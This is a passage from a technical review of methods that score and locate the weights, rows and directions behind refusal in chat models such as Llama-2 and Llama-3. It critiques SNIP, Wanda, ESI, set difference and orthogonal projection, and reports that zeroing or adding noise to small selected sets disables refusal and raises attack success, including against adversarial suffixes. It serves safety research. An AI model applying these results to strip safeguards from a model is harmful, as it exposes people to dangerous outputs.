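| Row A: promotes compliance mainly on harmful prompts | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Row B: promotes compliance on all prompts | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.60 | −0.29 |
| Row C: like A, but important for language | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

Row B has the highest harmful rank and the lowest score. The penalty removes most of row C's contrast, and without the penalty row C would come close to row A.

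Percentile ranks make layers comparable but discard the size of an effect. A row at the 99th percentile may have a hundred times the relevance of one at the 90th, or barely more. Discarding the positive part of the relevance also hides opposing effects. A row with relevance −2 on one harmful prompt and +2 on another gets the same average, 1, as a row with −1 on both, although the first row's net effect is zero. SNIP's absolute value has a similar problem, but here every selected row at least promotes compliance on some harmful prompts.

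The contrast depends on having a signed score. Eswar and colleagues also tried replacing the relevance scores with a ranking of rows by average activity, which has no sign. On Llama-3.1-8B, at most 0.01% of the top rows had a contrast larger than 0.5 in either direction, compared with 1.9% to 8.5% for integrated gradients and LRP. The same rows rank high in activity on both kinds of prompt, so the subtraction leaves little. With integrated gradients and LRP, the contrast still varied by topic and was usually strongest for hate, followed by crime, adult content, medicine and law.

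### Rows that promote compliance

The contrastive score is meant to identify rows whose removal increases refusal, the opposite of what Wei and colleagues looked for. This aim makes sense for the models involved. The unedited Llama-3.1-8B refused only 2.4% of the harmful legal prompts and 48.8% of the hateful ones, so there was a lot of room to increase refusal.

It also limits what we can learn from the score about where refusal comes from. Zeroing a row that favours "Sure" may let an existing tendency to refuse prevail, and the rows that detect harm and produce the refusal may be elsewhere. Eswar and colleagues claim only that the top rows are sufficient to install refusal, and that random rows in the same layers aren't. They don't claim that the top rows are necessary or form a unique mechanism. They also note that the construction could be reversed, and they withheld anything optimised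 for removing refusal.

They describe refusal as concentrated in the MLP because 77.6% of LRP's top 1% of rows in Llama-3.1-8B belong to the gate and up projections. But those projections contain 28,672 of the 43,008 rows in each block, so a random selection would put 66.7% of its rows there. In Qwen3-8B the share is 69.4%, against about 63% for a random selection. The concentration is real but modest, and part of it may come from the penalty, since Eswar and colleagues report that many of the rows that matter for language are in the down projection.

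### Differentiating a safety judge

The margin covers one token. Expected Safety Impact (ESI), the third score that Qi and colleagues compared with SNIP and the plain gradient, uses the model's complete reply. Qi and colleagues start with the average safety of the replies to harmful requests:

$$S(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[s(y)\big], \qquad s(y) = P_{\text{judge}}(\text{safe} \mid y).$$

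Here $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights, $x$ is a request from AdvBench, $y$ is a reply sampled from the model, and the judge is another language model, Llama-Guard-3-8B. The score of weight $\theta_i$ is

$$\mathrm{ESI}_i = \left|\sigma_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial \theta_i}\right|,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is a standard deviation that stands for how far the weight is likely to move.

This target solves the cancellation problem in a different way from the margin. For any response distribution, the gradient of the average rating is

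$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \theta_i} = \mathbb{E}\left[s(y)\,\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right].$$

The derivative of the log-likelihood averages to zero over the model's own replies, so this expression is the covariance between a reply's rating and that derivative. A weight that affects only the phrasing of a refusal changes which replies are likely, but all those replies get about the same rating, so the covariance is close to zero. A weight that shifts probability from harmful answers to safe ones has a large covariance. The method works poorly if the model refuses every time, because the ratings then hardly vary and the gradient almost vanishes for every weight, including those that cause the refusals.

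Qi and colleagues don't estimate the covariance directly. They send the gradient back through the judge, which is difficult because a reply consists of separate tokens, and a tiny change in a weight either leaves a token as it was or replaces it with another. Their solution is to soften the choice. The Gumbel-Softmax method adds random noise $g$ to the logits $l$ and computes

$$\tilde{y} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{l + g}{\tau}\right).$$

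The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which ensures that the token with the largest noisy logit is a sample from the model's distribution. The softmax replaces that single token with a weighted blend of tokens, and lowering the temperature $\tau$ shifts more of the weight to the token with the largest noisy logit. For two tokens with noisy logits of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives weights of 73% and 27%, while a temperature of 0.1 gives the first token more than 99.99%.

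A low temperature keeps the reply close to real text, but most tokens then pass back almost no gradient, while the few with nearly tied logits pass back a lot. In this example, the derivative of the first token's share with respect to its own logit is about 0.2 at a temperature of 1 and about 0.0005 at 0.1. The uneven gradients can make the estimate noisy, so it needs more sampled replies.

The judge and the model may also divide text into different tokens. Qi and colleagues connect the two vocabularies with a matrix that has a 1 where two tokens are spelled identically and a 0 elsewhere, so tokens without an exact match are lost. This loss seems to have little effect, since repeating the experiments with GPTFuzz, a judge built on the older RoBERTa model, gave nearly the same results.

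The target is a judge's rating of safety rather than refusal, so a harmless change of subject can score as well as a clear refusal, and perhaps nonsense can too. The sign of the gradient is meaningful here, but ESI discards it by taking the absolute value at the end. As with SNIP, the top weights therefore include both those that make replies safer and those that make them less safe.

### What the standard deviation covers

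Qi and colleagues say they compute $\sigma_i$ from the model checkpoint, the saved file of weights, but not over which group of weights. They introduce $\sigma_i$ to account for how the spread of weights varies across modules and layers, which suggests one value per matrix.

If so, the gradient alone determines the ranking within each matrix, but $\sigma_i$ still affects the overall selection because Qi and colleagues pick the top weights across the whole model. For example, a weight with a gradient of 0.5 in a matrix with $\sigma = 0.01$ scores 0.005, while a weight with a smaller gradient of 0.3 in a matrix with $\sigma = 0.02$ scores 0.006 and so ranks higher.

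ESI is then close to SNIP with each weight's own size replaced by the typical size in its matrix. Weights normally distributed around zero have an average size of about $0.8\sigma$. Like the plain gradient, ESI is therefore better suited to predictions about fine-tuning than about ablation.

In Qi and colleagues' noise tests, adding noise to the weights chosen by ESI weakened refusal more than adding it to those chosen by any rival score. But ESI differs from SNIP in both the target and the multiplier, and no score in the comparison changes only one of them. Testing the judge's gradient multiplied by each weight's own size, or the likelihood's gradient multiplied by $\sigma$, would help separate the two effects. The derivations suggest that most of the gain comes from the target, since $\sigma$ probably affects only comparisons between matrices.

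Qi and colleagues also added up ESI by layer. In ordinary models, the totals were highest in the middle layers, particularly in the value projections. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many alternative MLPs, the totals were highest in the MLPs of late layers. The rows Eswar and colleagues identified were mostly in the gate and up projections instead. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Eswar and colleagues' score measures how much a row promotes compliance, while ESI measures how much a single weight affects safety in either direction.

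### Learning which parts to select

All the methods so far measure each part once and then sort the parts by score. Matryoshka attribution instead learns the order by trial, using gradient descent to adjust the scores while the model's weights stay fixed. It is named after Russian nesting dolls because each selected set fits inside the next larger one.

In the version for internal activity, each part $H$ has a learned score $s_H$ and a mask value $\alpha_H$ between 0 and 1. A mask of 1 leaves the part alone, a mask of 0 replaces its value with the one from a second prompt, and anything between blends the two. Every training step goes as follows:

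1. Pick a random budget $k$, the number of parts to keep.
2. Set each mask to $\alpha_H = \mathrm{sigmoid}(s_H + c)$, with the constant $c$ chosen so that the masks add up to $k$.
3. Run the partly masked model and measure how far its output is from the desired one.
4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent to reduce that loss.

With scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives masks of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. A budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every mask rises with the budget, so a part that belongs to a small set also belongs to every larger one. Because the budget is random, a single training run produces an order that works at all sizes. Earlier mask-learning methods penalized keeping too many parts and needed a separate run for each size. Arora and colleagues estimate that such a sweep takes about 50 times as much compute as their method.

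The first step of training is nearly the same as expected gradients. All the scores start at zero, so all the masks are equal, and the model is at a random point on the straight line between the two prompts. Arora and colleagues prove that, after one step of ordinary gradient descent, the expected scores equal integrated gradients with some points on the path weighted more than others, minus the average over all parts. Subtracting this average doesn't change how the parts rank.

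After that, the methods diverge. Expected gradients keeps measuring on the same straight line, where all the parts fade in together. Matryoshka attribution measures each new gradient in a model where the parts with high scores are mostly present and the others mostly replaced. If $g_H$ is the rate at which the loss changes as part $H$ is restored, the gradient for its score is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial s_H} = \alpha_H(1 - \alpha_H)\,(g_H - \bar g),$$

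where $\bar g$ is a weighted average over all the parts. The factor $\alpha_H(1-\alpha_H)$ is largest when the mask is 0.5, so training concentrates on parts near the cutoff, whose place in the order is least settled.

This feedback lets the method take backups into account. Suppose a behaviour has strength

$$\min(1,\ a+b) + 0.4c, \qquad a = b = c = 1.$$

Integrated gradients gives $a$ and $b$ 0.5 each and $c$ 0.4. Keeping the top two, $a$ and $b$, preserves a strength of 1. But $b$ adds nothing once $a$ is present, so keeping $a$ and $c$ preserves the full 1.4. The best order for keeping parts is therefore $a$, $c$, $b$ or $b$, $c$, $a$. Training can find either order, but it needs some randomness to break the tie between $a$ and $b$.

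That order would be a bad guide to ablation. Removing $a$ and $c$ leaves $b$ in place and the strength at 1, while removing $a$ and $b$ lowers it to 0.4. A learned order fits the question in its loss function, so an order trained to find which parts are enough to produce the behaviour may not show which parts must be removed to stop it. On a public benchmark for finding parts that are enough, Arora and colleagues' method scored 5.6 and the next best entry 1.95. However, the benchmark uses narrow tasks such as arithmetic and multiple choice, and integrated gradients did better for some kinds of part on a second measure that rewards small sets.

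For weights, Arora and colleagues compare two versions of a model instead of two prompts. If $\theta_{\text{chat}}$ are the weights of the finished chat model and $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ those from before post-training, the blended model has weights

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{chat}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{pre}} - \theta_{\text{chat}}),$$

with one mask value for each group of weights. The groups are vectors as long as the residual stream: a row of the gate or up projection, for example, but a column of the down projection. A mask of 1 now means that a group returns to its earlier values. The loss concerns the effect of changing the selected groups, which makes this version closer to an ablation test.

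Like ESI, Arora and colleagues' method targets a judge's rating of complete replies, but it doesn't differentiate the judge. It samples several replies to each prompt, compares each rating with the group's average, and uses the differences to weight the gradients of the replies' log-likelihoods. This directly estimates the covariance described above, without softened tokens or matching vocabularies. The method has the same limitation, since a group of replies with identical ratings adds nothing to the scores, and the algorithm leaves such groups out.

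Used this way on two Llama models, the method found small groups of weights tied to refusal and damaged other abilities less than expected gradients did. It locates a narrower category of weights than the other scores do. It gives no credit to a weight that pretraining had already set to a useful value and post-training didn't change, even if the model couldn't refuse without it.

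## Separating safety weights from utility weights

A weight can score high on safety data without being specific to refusal, because refusing also takes general abilities such as reading the request and writing a sentence. To isolate refusal, researchers have to exclude whatever the model also uses for ordinary tasks, and the result depends a good deal on how they do this.

### Set difference

For single weights, Wei and colleagues use set difference. They score every weight once on safety data and once on utility data. In each row they take the top $q$% of weights by safety score, then drop any that are also in the top $p$% by utility score:

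$$S(p,q) = S^{\text{safety}}(q) \setminus S^{\text{utility}}(p).$$

They used SNIP scores for this, because SNIP did slightly better than Wanda in their early experiments.

The sizes of the remaining sets show how much the two rankings overlap. A query projection in Llama-2-7B-chat has 4,096 weights per row, so the top 5% is about 205 weights. With both cutoffs at 5%, Wei and colleagues were left with 2.41% of all weights, or about 99 per row. The other 106 top safety weights in the row, or 52%, must also be among its top 205 utility weights. If the two rankings were unrelated, the two lists would share only about 10 weights.

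The two sets share 5 − 2.41 = 2.59% of all weights and together cover 5 + 5 − 2.59 = 7.41%, so their IoU is 2.59/7.41, or 0.35.

| Both cutoffs | Weights left | Share of top safety weights also in the utility set | IoU | IoU of random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.63% | 37% | 0.23 | 0.005 |
| 4% | 2.03% | 49% | 0.33 | 0.020 |
| 5% | 2.41% | 52% | 0.35 | 0.026 |
| 6% | 2.75% | 54% | 0.37 | 0.031 |

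The larger Llama-2-13B-chat gives similar figures. With both cutoffs at 1%, removing the top utility weights from the top safety weights leaves 0.66% of the model's weights, so 34% of the top safety weights are also top utility weights. With both cutoffs at 3%, 1.72% of the model's weights are left, so the overlap is 43%.

An IoU of 0.35 is evidence that refusing and answering share weights, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison with the 0.026 expected from random sets suggests. Both SNIP scores multiply a gradient by the size of the same weight, so large weights tend to rank high on any data. If a row's weights and gradients followed normal distributions, and its gradients on refusals were unrelated to its gradients on ordinary answers, the two top-5% sets would still share about 22% of their weights, for an IoU of about 0.12. Wei and colleagues average absolute gradients over many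 examples. These averages may vary less from weight to weight than normally distributed gradients would, in which case weight size would explain even more of the overlap.

### Choosing the cutoffs

The scores have no natural cutoff, at 5% or anywhere else, that separates the safety weights from the rest. Wei and colleagues tried values of $p$ and $q$ from 0.1% to 90% and listed the combinations that most weakened refusal while keeping average accuracy above 0.5. For the 7B model, the listed sets contain between 0.46% and 2.99% of the weights. In the best combinations, $p$ and $q$ were close together and both between 3% and 9%.

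Wei and colleagues found that safety-only regions make up about 3% of weights, but when they compared their methods, they considered only sets below 3% of weights and edits to fewer than 100 of 4,096 directions (about 2.5%). These figures are therefore closer to search limits than to measured sizes. The results do show that a set this small can be enough to disable refusal, but a looser limit on the search or a stricter limit on lost accuracy would have given a different percentage. And because they chose the cutoffs based on the effect of removal, that effect isn't independent evidence that the cutoffs are in the right place.

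Set difference also ignores how far a weight is from either cutoff. Here are three invented weights, with both cutoffs at 5%. A percentile of 95.1 means the weight outranks 95.1% of its row.

| | Safety percentile | Utility percentile | In the safety-only set? | Safety minus utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight A | 95.1 | 94.9 | yes | 0.2 |
| Weight B | 99.9 | 95.1 | no | 4.8 |
| Weight C | 94.9 | 10.0 | no | 84.9 |

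Weight A is selected although it matters about equally for both kinds of text. Weight C just misses the safety cutoff, although it has by far the largest gap between its ranks. With a different sample of calibration data, C could easily be selected and A left out.

Another problem is that small utility contributions add up. Every weight in the safety-only set is below the utility cutoff, but many may be only just below it. In a row with normally distributed weights and inputs that are equally active on ordinary text, the top 5% of weights account for about 28% of the sum of squared contributions to the output. The next 2.41% account for another 8%, more than three times their share of the weights, and set difference does not exclude them. In the worst case, the safety-only set would consist of exactly those weights. Wei and colleagues' 5% set evidently contributed to utility, since removing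 it lowered average accuracy from 0.58 to 0.51.

The utility data matter as much as the cutoffs, because a weight counts as a utility weight only if the model needs it for the examples in the calibration set. Wei and colleagues used Alpaca-Cleaned, a public collection of instructions and answers, and filtered out safety-related examples by searching for sensitive phrases. A weight used mainly for a skill that is rare in Alpaca could end up in the safety-only set. So could a weight for apologising or for reading about weapons, since the filtered data contain little of either. Subtracting the utility weights removes what refusals share with ordinary answers but leaves every other difference between the two, including differences unrelated to the decision to refuse.

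Li and colleagues subtracted utility weights in the same way from the sets of weights they found with several safety datasets. The sets overlapped less afterward, which the researchers took as a sign that safety and utility are entangled.

### Short and full refusals

Wei and colleagues made two versions of their safety data, each with 7,220 pairs based on the same 420 harmful instructions. One version contains the whole refusal, while the other contains only the opening judgement, such as "I am sorry", which cuts the average length of an example from 176 tokens to 49.

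When Wei and colleagues removed the safety-only sets, the trade-off between refusal and accuracy was very similar for the short and full versions. They concluded that the opening judgement is as effective as the full text for finding safety-critical weights. One would have expected the short version to work better, because a full refusal also includes an explanation, and tokens in the explanation can contribute far more to the gradient than the opening words do, as the SNIP section showed.

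This fits other evidence that a refusal depends heavily on its first few words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training would be harder to circumvent if developers protected the model's probabilities for the first few tokens of its reply. *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (Li and Kim, 2024) proposes that safety training mainly teaches a model to choose between fulfilling and refusing a request. Li and Kim added the start of either a refusal or a harmful answer to harmful requests and measured how far each addition moved the model's internal activity. The refusal moved it less than the harmful answer did in safety-trained Llama models, but the reverse was true in models trained only to follow instructions. Li and Kim call this evidence necessary but not sufficient for their hypothesis.

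Set difference may also be helping here. The explanation in a full refusal is mostly ordinary prose, so many of the weights behind it should also rank high on the utility data and be excluded. If so, the subtraction corrects part of the bias toward wording that SNIP gets from long refusals. But the comparison covers only the effects of removing the selected weights. Quite different sets of weights can produce the same trade-off, so the result doesn't show that short and full refusals select the same weights.

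The choice did matter when Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the *lowest* safety scores. Attack success rates under adversarial conditions then changed more with the short version than with the full one.

### Overlap by layer

The overlap between safety and utility weights varies across the model. Wei and colleagues calculated the IoU separately for each matrix in Llama-2-7B-chat, using SNIP scores and cutoffs of 5%. The IoU was lower in the MLP than in attention, with sharp peaks in some matrices.

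They found the same pattern for directions. For each matrix they took the 100 strongest output directions on safety data, $U^s$, and on utility data, $U^u$, and computed

$$\phi = \frac{\lVert (U^u)^\top U^s \rVert_F^2}{100}.$$

The similarity is 1 when the two groups of directions span the same space and 0 when every direction in one group is at right angles to every direction in the other. Two random groups of 100 directions among 4,096 would score about 0.024. The similarity was again lower in the MLP layers. Wei and colleagues suggest that these layers keep different behaviours more distinct.

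If safety and utility weights overlap less in the MLP, it should hold more than its proportional share of the safety-only weights, because every row starts with the same percentage of top safety weights and the MLP rows lose fewer of them to the overlap. But in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, the MLP holds 63% of the safety-only weights, compared with about 67% of all the weights in the blocks. That safety-only set, based on Wanda scores for the same model, contains 2.95% of the weights, of which 1.87 percentage points are in the MLP. The two papers use different scores, and the later one may not have used the same cutoffs for every matrix, so they don't flatly contradict each other. Still, the layer-wise finding may be partly due to the use of SNIP.

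Low overlap means that the safety and utility rankings are very different, which can happen even in a matrix with no influence on refusal. It therefore doesn't show that a layer is important for safety. Qi and colleagues found the highest safety totals in the value projections, which are part of attention.

### Orthogonal projection

Set difference doesn't work for directions. A strong safety direction is rarely identical to a strong utility direction, so there are no shared members to cross off, but the two can still point partly the same way. Wei and colleagues therefore keep only the part of the safety directions that is at right angles to the utility directions. They run ActSVD on both datasets, and let $\Pi^s$ and $\Pi^u$ be the projections onto the strongest safety and utility directions. The safety-only part of the layer is

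$$\Delta W = (I - \Pi^u)\,\Pi^s\, W,$$

and they test it by replacing $W$ with $W - \Delta W$. Read from right to left, the formula computes the layer's output, keeps the part along the safety directions, and discards from that whatever lies along the utility directions.

Suppose a layer has two outputs, with a utility direction of (1, 0) and a safety direction of (0.6, 0.8). Ordinary text then uses only the first output.

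| | Output before | Part along safety direction | Part the edit subtracts | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | (0, 4) | (3, 0) |
| Ordinary text | (5, 0) | (1.8, 2.4) | (0, 2.4) | (5, −2.4) |

The first output stays the same in both rows. This holds for every input because $\Pi^u(I - \Pi^u) = 0$, which means the edit can't change the part of an output that lies along a protected utility direction. The edit removes the rest of the refusal.

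The edit also changes the second component of the ordinary output from 0 to −2.4, because an output along (1, 0) lies partly along the safety direction, and the edit subtracts the second component of that part. Protecting the utility directions therefore doesn't guarantee that outputs on ordinary text stay the same. On ordinary text, later blocks now receive a signal in a direction where it was zero before, and the effect depends on how they process it.

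The size of this side effect depends on the angle $\theta$ between the two directions. For outputs of length 1, the edit changes the refusal output by $\sin\theta$ and the ordinary output by $\sin\theta\cos\theta$. The ordinary output doesn't change when the directions are at right angles, and it changes by half its length when they are 45 degrees apart. When the directions nearly coincide, both changes are small but almost equal, so the edit is hardly specific to refusal.

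Orthogonal projection also needs cutoffs, which set how many safety directions and how many utility directions count as strong. Wei and colleagues again chose them by a grid search on the results. Of the five best settings they list for the 7B model, three edit at most 6 directions and two edit at most 96, so here too the size of the "safety region" depends heavily on the setting. The method doesn't protect utility directions below the cutoff, though the compression experiments on BERT showed that weak directions can matter.

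Some researchers doubt that weight space contains separate safety directions. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They applied SVD to the change that alignment, or training purely on safe answers, had made to each matrix, and treated its strongest directions as a candidate safety subspace. Then they fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each update in the subspace.

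The harmful and mathematical updates had the same share of their energy in the subspace, whereas the harmful ones should have depended on it more if it were specific to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues report that updates along the top directions were more effective than updates along random ones, both at improving mathematics and at making the model harmful. The difference could be slight, though. When three quarters of the directions were kept, harmfulness on a five-point scale was 3.66 for the top directions and 3.55 for random ones in Llama-3.2-1B, and 1.90 and 1.92 respectively in Qwen-2.5-1.5B.

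They also fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers and removed the part of the update inside the subspace. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together. Removing the top directions lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did, but reduced harmfulness at about the same rate.

These results bear only indirectly on Wei and colleagues' projection. Wei and colleagues take their directions from a layer's outputs, while Ponkshe and colleagues take theirs from changes in weights. More importantly, Ponkshe and colleagues did not first project out the directions that serve utility. They found that the strongest directions serve every kind of task. This agrees with what Wei and colleagues saw when they removed a layer's top safety direction, and it is why Wei and colleagues project out the utility directions. Another of Ponkshe and colleagues' findings is harder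 to reconcile with a distinct safety region. They compared the weight updates from safety training, harmful training and useful training. If safety had its own directions, safety training and harmful training should both change them, so their updates should be the most similar pair, but they never were and were sometimes the least similar.

### Penalties instead of cutoffs

Eswar and colleagues subtract a penalty from their contrastive score, $\lambda$ times a row's rank by importance for predicting ordinary text, rather than applying a hard utility cutoff. A row that matters somewhat for language can still be selected if its contrast is strong enough, and a row that would fall just under a cutoff is still penalized. The score's matched harmless prompts also control for subject better than Alpaca does.

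Ranks discard the size of an effect, so the penalty can be too large for rows that hardly matter for language and too small for the few that matter most. Like set difference, the penalty also scores each row separately, so it doesn't account for small losses that add up across many rows.

The penalty is necessary. Eswar and colleagues report that without it, removing the top rows ruined the model's perplexity as well as changing its refusals. But they too chose its strength by the outcome. For each combination of model, method and topic, they tried six values of $\lambda$ and six selection sizes, and kept the pair that gave the most refusals of harmful prompts while keeping refusals of harmless ones at or below 10% and perplexity at or below 100. The perplexity limit is lenient, since their successful edits for hate and crime raised perplexity by only 2 to 4. Neighbouring settings that met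 the limits gave refusal rates within about 0.1 to 0.2 of the best, so the results don't depend on one lucky pair, but choosing the best pair somewhat inflates the exact rates.

### Sorting every unit into four groups

The methods above look only for weights, rows or directions tied to a target behaviour. Li and Kim classify the whole model. Their units are larger than single weights: in the MLP, a unit is one input of the down projection together with the rows of the gate and up projections that produce it. With $X_j$ for the unit's values over the calibration data and $W_{:,j}$ for the column of weights that reads it, its score is

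$$I_j = \operatorname{Var}(X_j)\,\lVert W_{:,j}\rVert^2 .$$

This is the average squared change in the layer's output if the unit always took its mean value. Unlike Wanda, it gives nothing to an input that is large but constant. Li and Kim compute a safety score $I^S$ and a utility score $I^U$ for every unit, and sort the units in three steps:

1. Units with the smallest sums $I^S + I^U$ are redundant.
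2. Of the others, those with the largest differences $I^S - I^U$ are safety units, and those with the smallest are utility units.
3. Whatever remains is "complex", meaning shared.

| | Safety | Utility | Redundant | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 1.3% | 13.3% | 14.8% | 70.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.4% | 6.8% | 6.6% | 85.2% |

The small safety group seems to confirm Wei and colleagues' finding with a different score and a different unit. But Li and Kim also set the group sizes by results. They started with large groups and shrank each one until removing it did little harm to the ability it was not supposed to serve. The shared group is the remainder, so the 70.6% figure doesn't measure how many units serve both purposes. The groups also don't fully separate safety from utility. Removing the utility group from Llama-2-7B-chat raised the average attack success rate from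 10% to 28%, although perplexity rose from 6.5 to 180, so some of the "successes" may have been broken text.

Subtracting raw scores favours units that are important for both safety and utility. A unit with a safety score of 1,000 and a utility score of 990 has a difference of 10, while a unit with scores of 8 and 1 has a difference of only 7, even though its safety score is eight times its utility score. Ranking by ratios would reverse this order, but would also promote units whose scores are both tiny. Eswar and colleagues use percentile ranks, which are a compromise between differences and ratios.

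Li and Kim also point out that "the safety units" can mean two things. SafeNeuron looks for the smallest set of units whose removal clearly weakens safety, then leaves out those that also matter on Wikipedia text. Li and Kim look for the largest set whose removal weakens safety while utility stays about the same. Suppose refusal depends on a chain of ten units, each passing a signal to the next. Removing any one breaks the chain, so the smallest set has one unit and the largest has all ten. Protecting refusal requires protecting all ten. This may be why, according to Li and Kim, SafeNeuron found too few safety units outside the general-purpose ones to preserve safety fully during later training.

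All of these methods assume that a unit's role is the same whenever the model uses it. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) gives a reason to doubt this. It identified the MLP activation units that matter most for safety and those that matter most for helpfulness, and found that the two rankings were highly correlated. It then copied the values of the units in both groups from a model trained for helpfulness into one trained for safety. In three comparisons, helpfulness rose by 2.1 to 9.3 points and harmfulness by 2.8 to 9.7. Copying values the other way lowered harmfulness by 8.3 to 12.9 points and helpfulness by 1.1 to 3.5. The same units serve both goals but need different values for each, so a shared unit may do a general job such as grammar, or its value may help determine whether the model refuses or helps.

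## Testing the scores by removing or disturbing the chosen weights

To test whether the scores find weights that cause refusal, researchers have set the chosen weights to zero, added random noise to them, or restored them to their values before post-training. The strength of each test depends mainly on its controls and on whether the researchers also measured the model's utility.

### Removing the top-scored weights

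In 2024, Wei and colleagues ran their tests on two Llama-2 chat models that are now old. Removing the top-scored safety weights from Llama-2-7B-chat ended refusal but also cut accuracy from 0.58 to about 0.35, whether the scores came from SNIP or Wanda. Removing only the top ActSVD direction from each layer was almost as damaging.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that removing the chosen weights can stop the model from writing grammatical text, and their keyword judge then counts the broken replies as successful attacks.

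Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the effect was specific to refusal. They give the cutoff for this test as 0.01, which presumably means 1%, since 0.01% of a row of 4,096 weights is less than half a weight. In another run, they removed the top 1% of weights by SNIP safety score but spared those also in the top 1% for utility. Accuracy was 0.54, and the attack success rate on plain requests was only 10%. Removing the shared weights as well, 0.37% of the total, lowered accuracy to about 0.35 and raised attack success to nearly 100%. Most of the apparent loss of refusal in the first run therefore depended on removing weights that the model also needs for ordinary tasks.

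### Removing safety-only sets

Safety-only sets were more informative. The table shows results for the sets that Wei and colleagues list as their best, with attack success measured on plain requests.

| Model | What they removed | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Under 1% of weights | 6–21% | 0.54–0.58 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 2–3% of weights | 70–92% | 0.51–0.53 |
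| Llama-2-7B-chat | Up to 96 directions per layer | 65–71% | 0.57–0.59 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | Under 1% of weights | 13–30% | 0.60 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 1.72% of weights | 96% | 0.54 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | Up to 120 directions per layer | 30–41%, and 91% in one case | 0.60–0.62, and 0.52 in that case |

These results are much better evidence that the scores found something specific to refusal, because the models could still answer questions. But the separation between safety and utility is far from complete. None of the listed sets of single weights ended most refusals without lowering accuracy. At an accuracy of 0.51, the 7B model kept only about two thirds of its original margin over guessing. Directions did better on the 7B model, where most refusals disappeared with almost no loss of accuracy. On the 13B model, they left most refusals in place, except in one case where accuracy also dropped.

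Wei and colleagues also tested the edited models under attack, for instance with adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text optimised to make a model comply. With under 1% of the 7B model's weights removed, these suffixes worked at least 94% of the time, but this is hard to interpret because some already worked on the unedited model. The 13B result is clearer because the same suffixes never worked on the unedited model. After the removal, they worked 82% to 92% of the time, and the edited model's accuracy was 0.60. Removing a small safety-only set can evidently weaken refusal well before the model starts to answer plain harmful requests.

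The main weakness of these tests is their choice of controls. Wei and colleagues compared safety-only sets with top-scored weights and with attention heads, but not with an equal number of random weights. When they removed random weights in a separate experiment, the model's safety declined noticeably and its accuracy fell below 0.5 by the time 10% of the weights were gone. Some of the effect of removing 3% could therefore come from general damage to the model, but probably not most of it, given how much accuracy the model kept.

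To test probing, Wei and colleagues ranked the 7B model's attention heads by the accuracy of the harmfulness classifiers described in the Wanda section, and removed between 10 and 300 of the top ones. At any given level of model accuracy, this weakened refusal less than removing a safety-only set of weights did. The comparison is not quite fair to probing, because heads are much larger units than weights and the probing method did not exclude heads that also serve utility. A fairer test would rank heads by SNIP, subtract the utility heads, and compare the result with the probing ranking.

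*How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* tested Llama-2-7B-chat again in October 2026, using a safety-only set based on Wanda and a low-rank method much like orthogonal projection. Both weakened refusal substantially. When the researchers edited only one type of MLP matrix, much of the effect remained and accuracy on a small benchmark stayed close to the original. They simulated changes to stored weights rather than producing hardware faults. They left comparisons with random weights and with weights chosen by size alone to future work, so the result could mean either that refusal depends especially on that type of matrix or that the model is sensitive to any deletion there.

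### Removing the lowest-scored weights

If high scores mark the weights behind refusal, removing the lowest-scored weights should leave refusal intact. Wei and colleagues removed growing shares of these weights from the 7B model, repeating each run with three random seeds. Accuracy stayed above 0.5 at shares well beyond the point where removing random weights pushed it below. Removing the low-scored weights also made the models slightly harder to attack.

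In the 13B model, removing the weights with the lowest SNIP scores slightly improved robustness against an attacker who sampled several replies and kept any harmful one, but removing those with the lowest Wanda scores reduced it. The SNIP benefit appears above 40% sparsity according to the paper's text, but below 40% according to a figure caption. Adversarial suffixes did not show a difference between the scores, because they kept failing whichever weights were removed, up to about 45% of the total.

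Wei and colleagues conclude that the lowest-scored weights may undermine safety, and that this validates the scores. The conclusion doesn't follow, because SNIP discards the sign. Weights that oppose refusal therefore score high, and removing a weight that scores near zero should change little. The small gain in robustness must have some other cause, such as many tiny effects adding up or a general change in how the pruned model responds to unusual input. The experiment does support the claim that SNIP can identify weights a model can spare, as it was designed to do.

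### Adding noise

Qi and colleagues disturbed weights instead of removing them. They ranked the weights of eight models by several scores computed on AdvBench prompts, added Gaussian noise to the top 0.1% to 5%, and measured attack success on two other benchmarks. Most of these models are much larger than those in the rest of this literature. The table gives the attack success rate in percent on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, with noise added to the top 1% of weights. ESI is their own score, based on the gradient of a safety judge's rating.

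| Model | No noise | Random weights | Plain gradient | Wanda | SNIP | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 15.3 | 15.6 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 37.6 | 59.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 16.2 | 16.9 | 37.5 | 40.0 | 42.8 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.0 | 13.4 | 17.4 | 18.1 | 19.2 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.5 | 20.1 | 26.5 | 27.3 | 31.8 | 45.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 20.1 | 21.2 | 40.1 | 43.2 | 47.0 | 66.8 |
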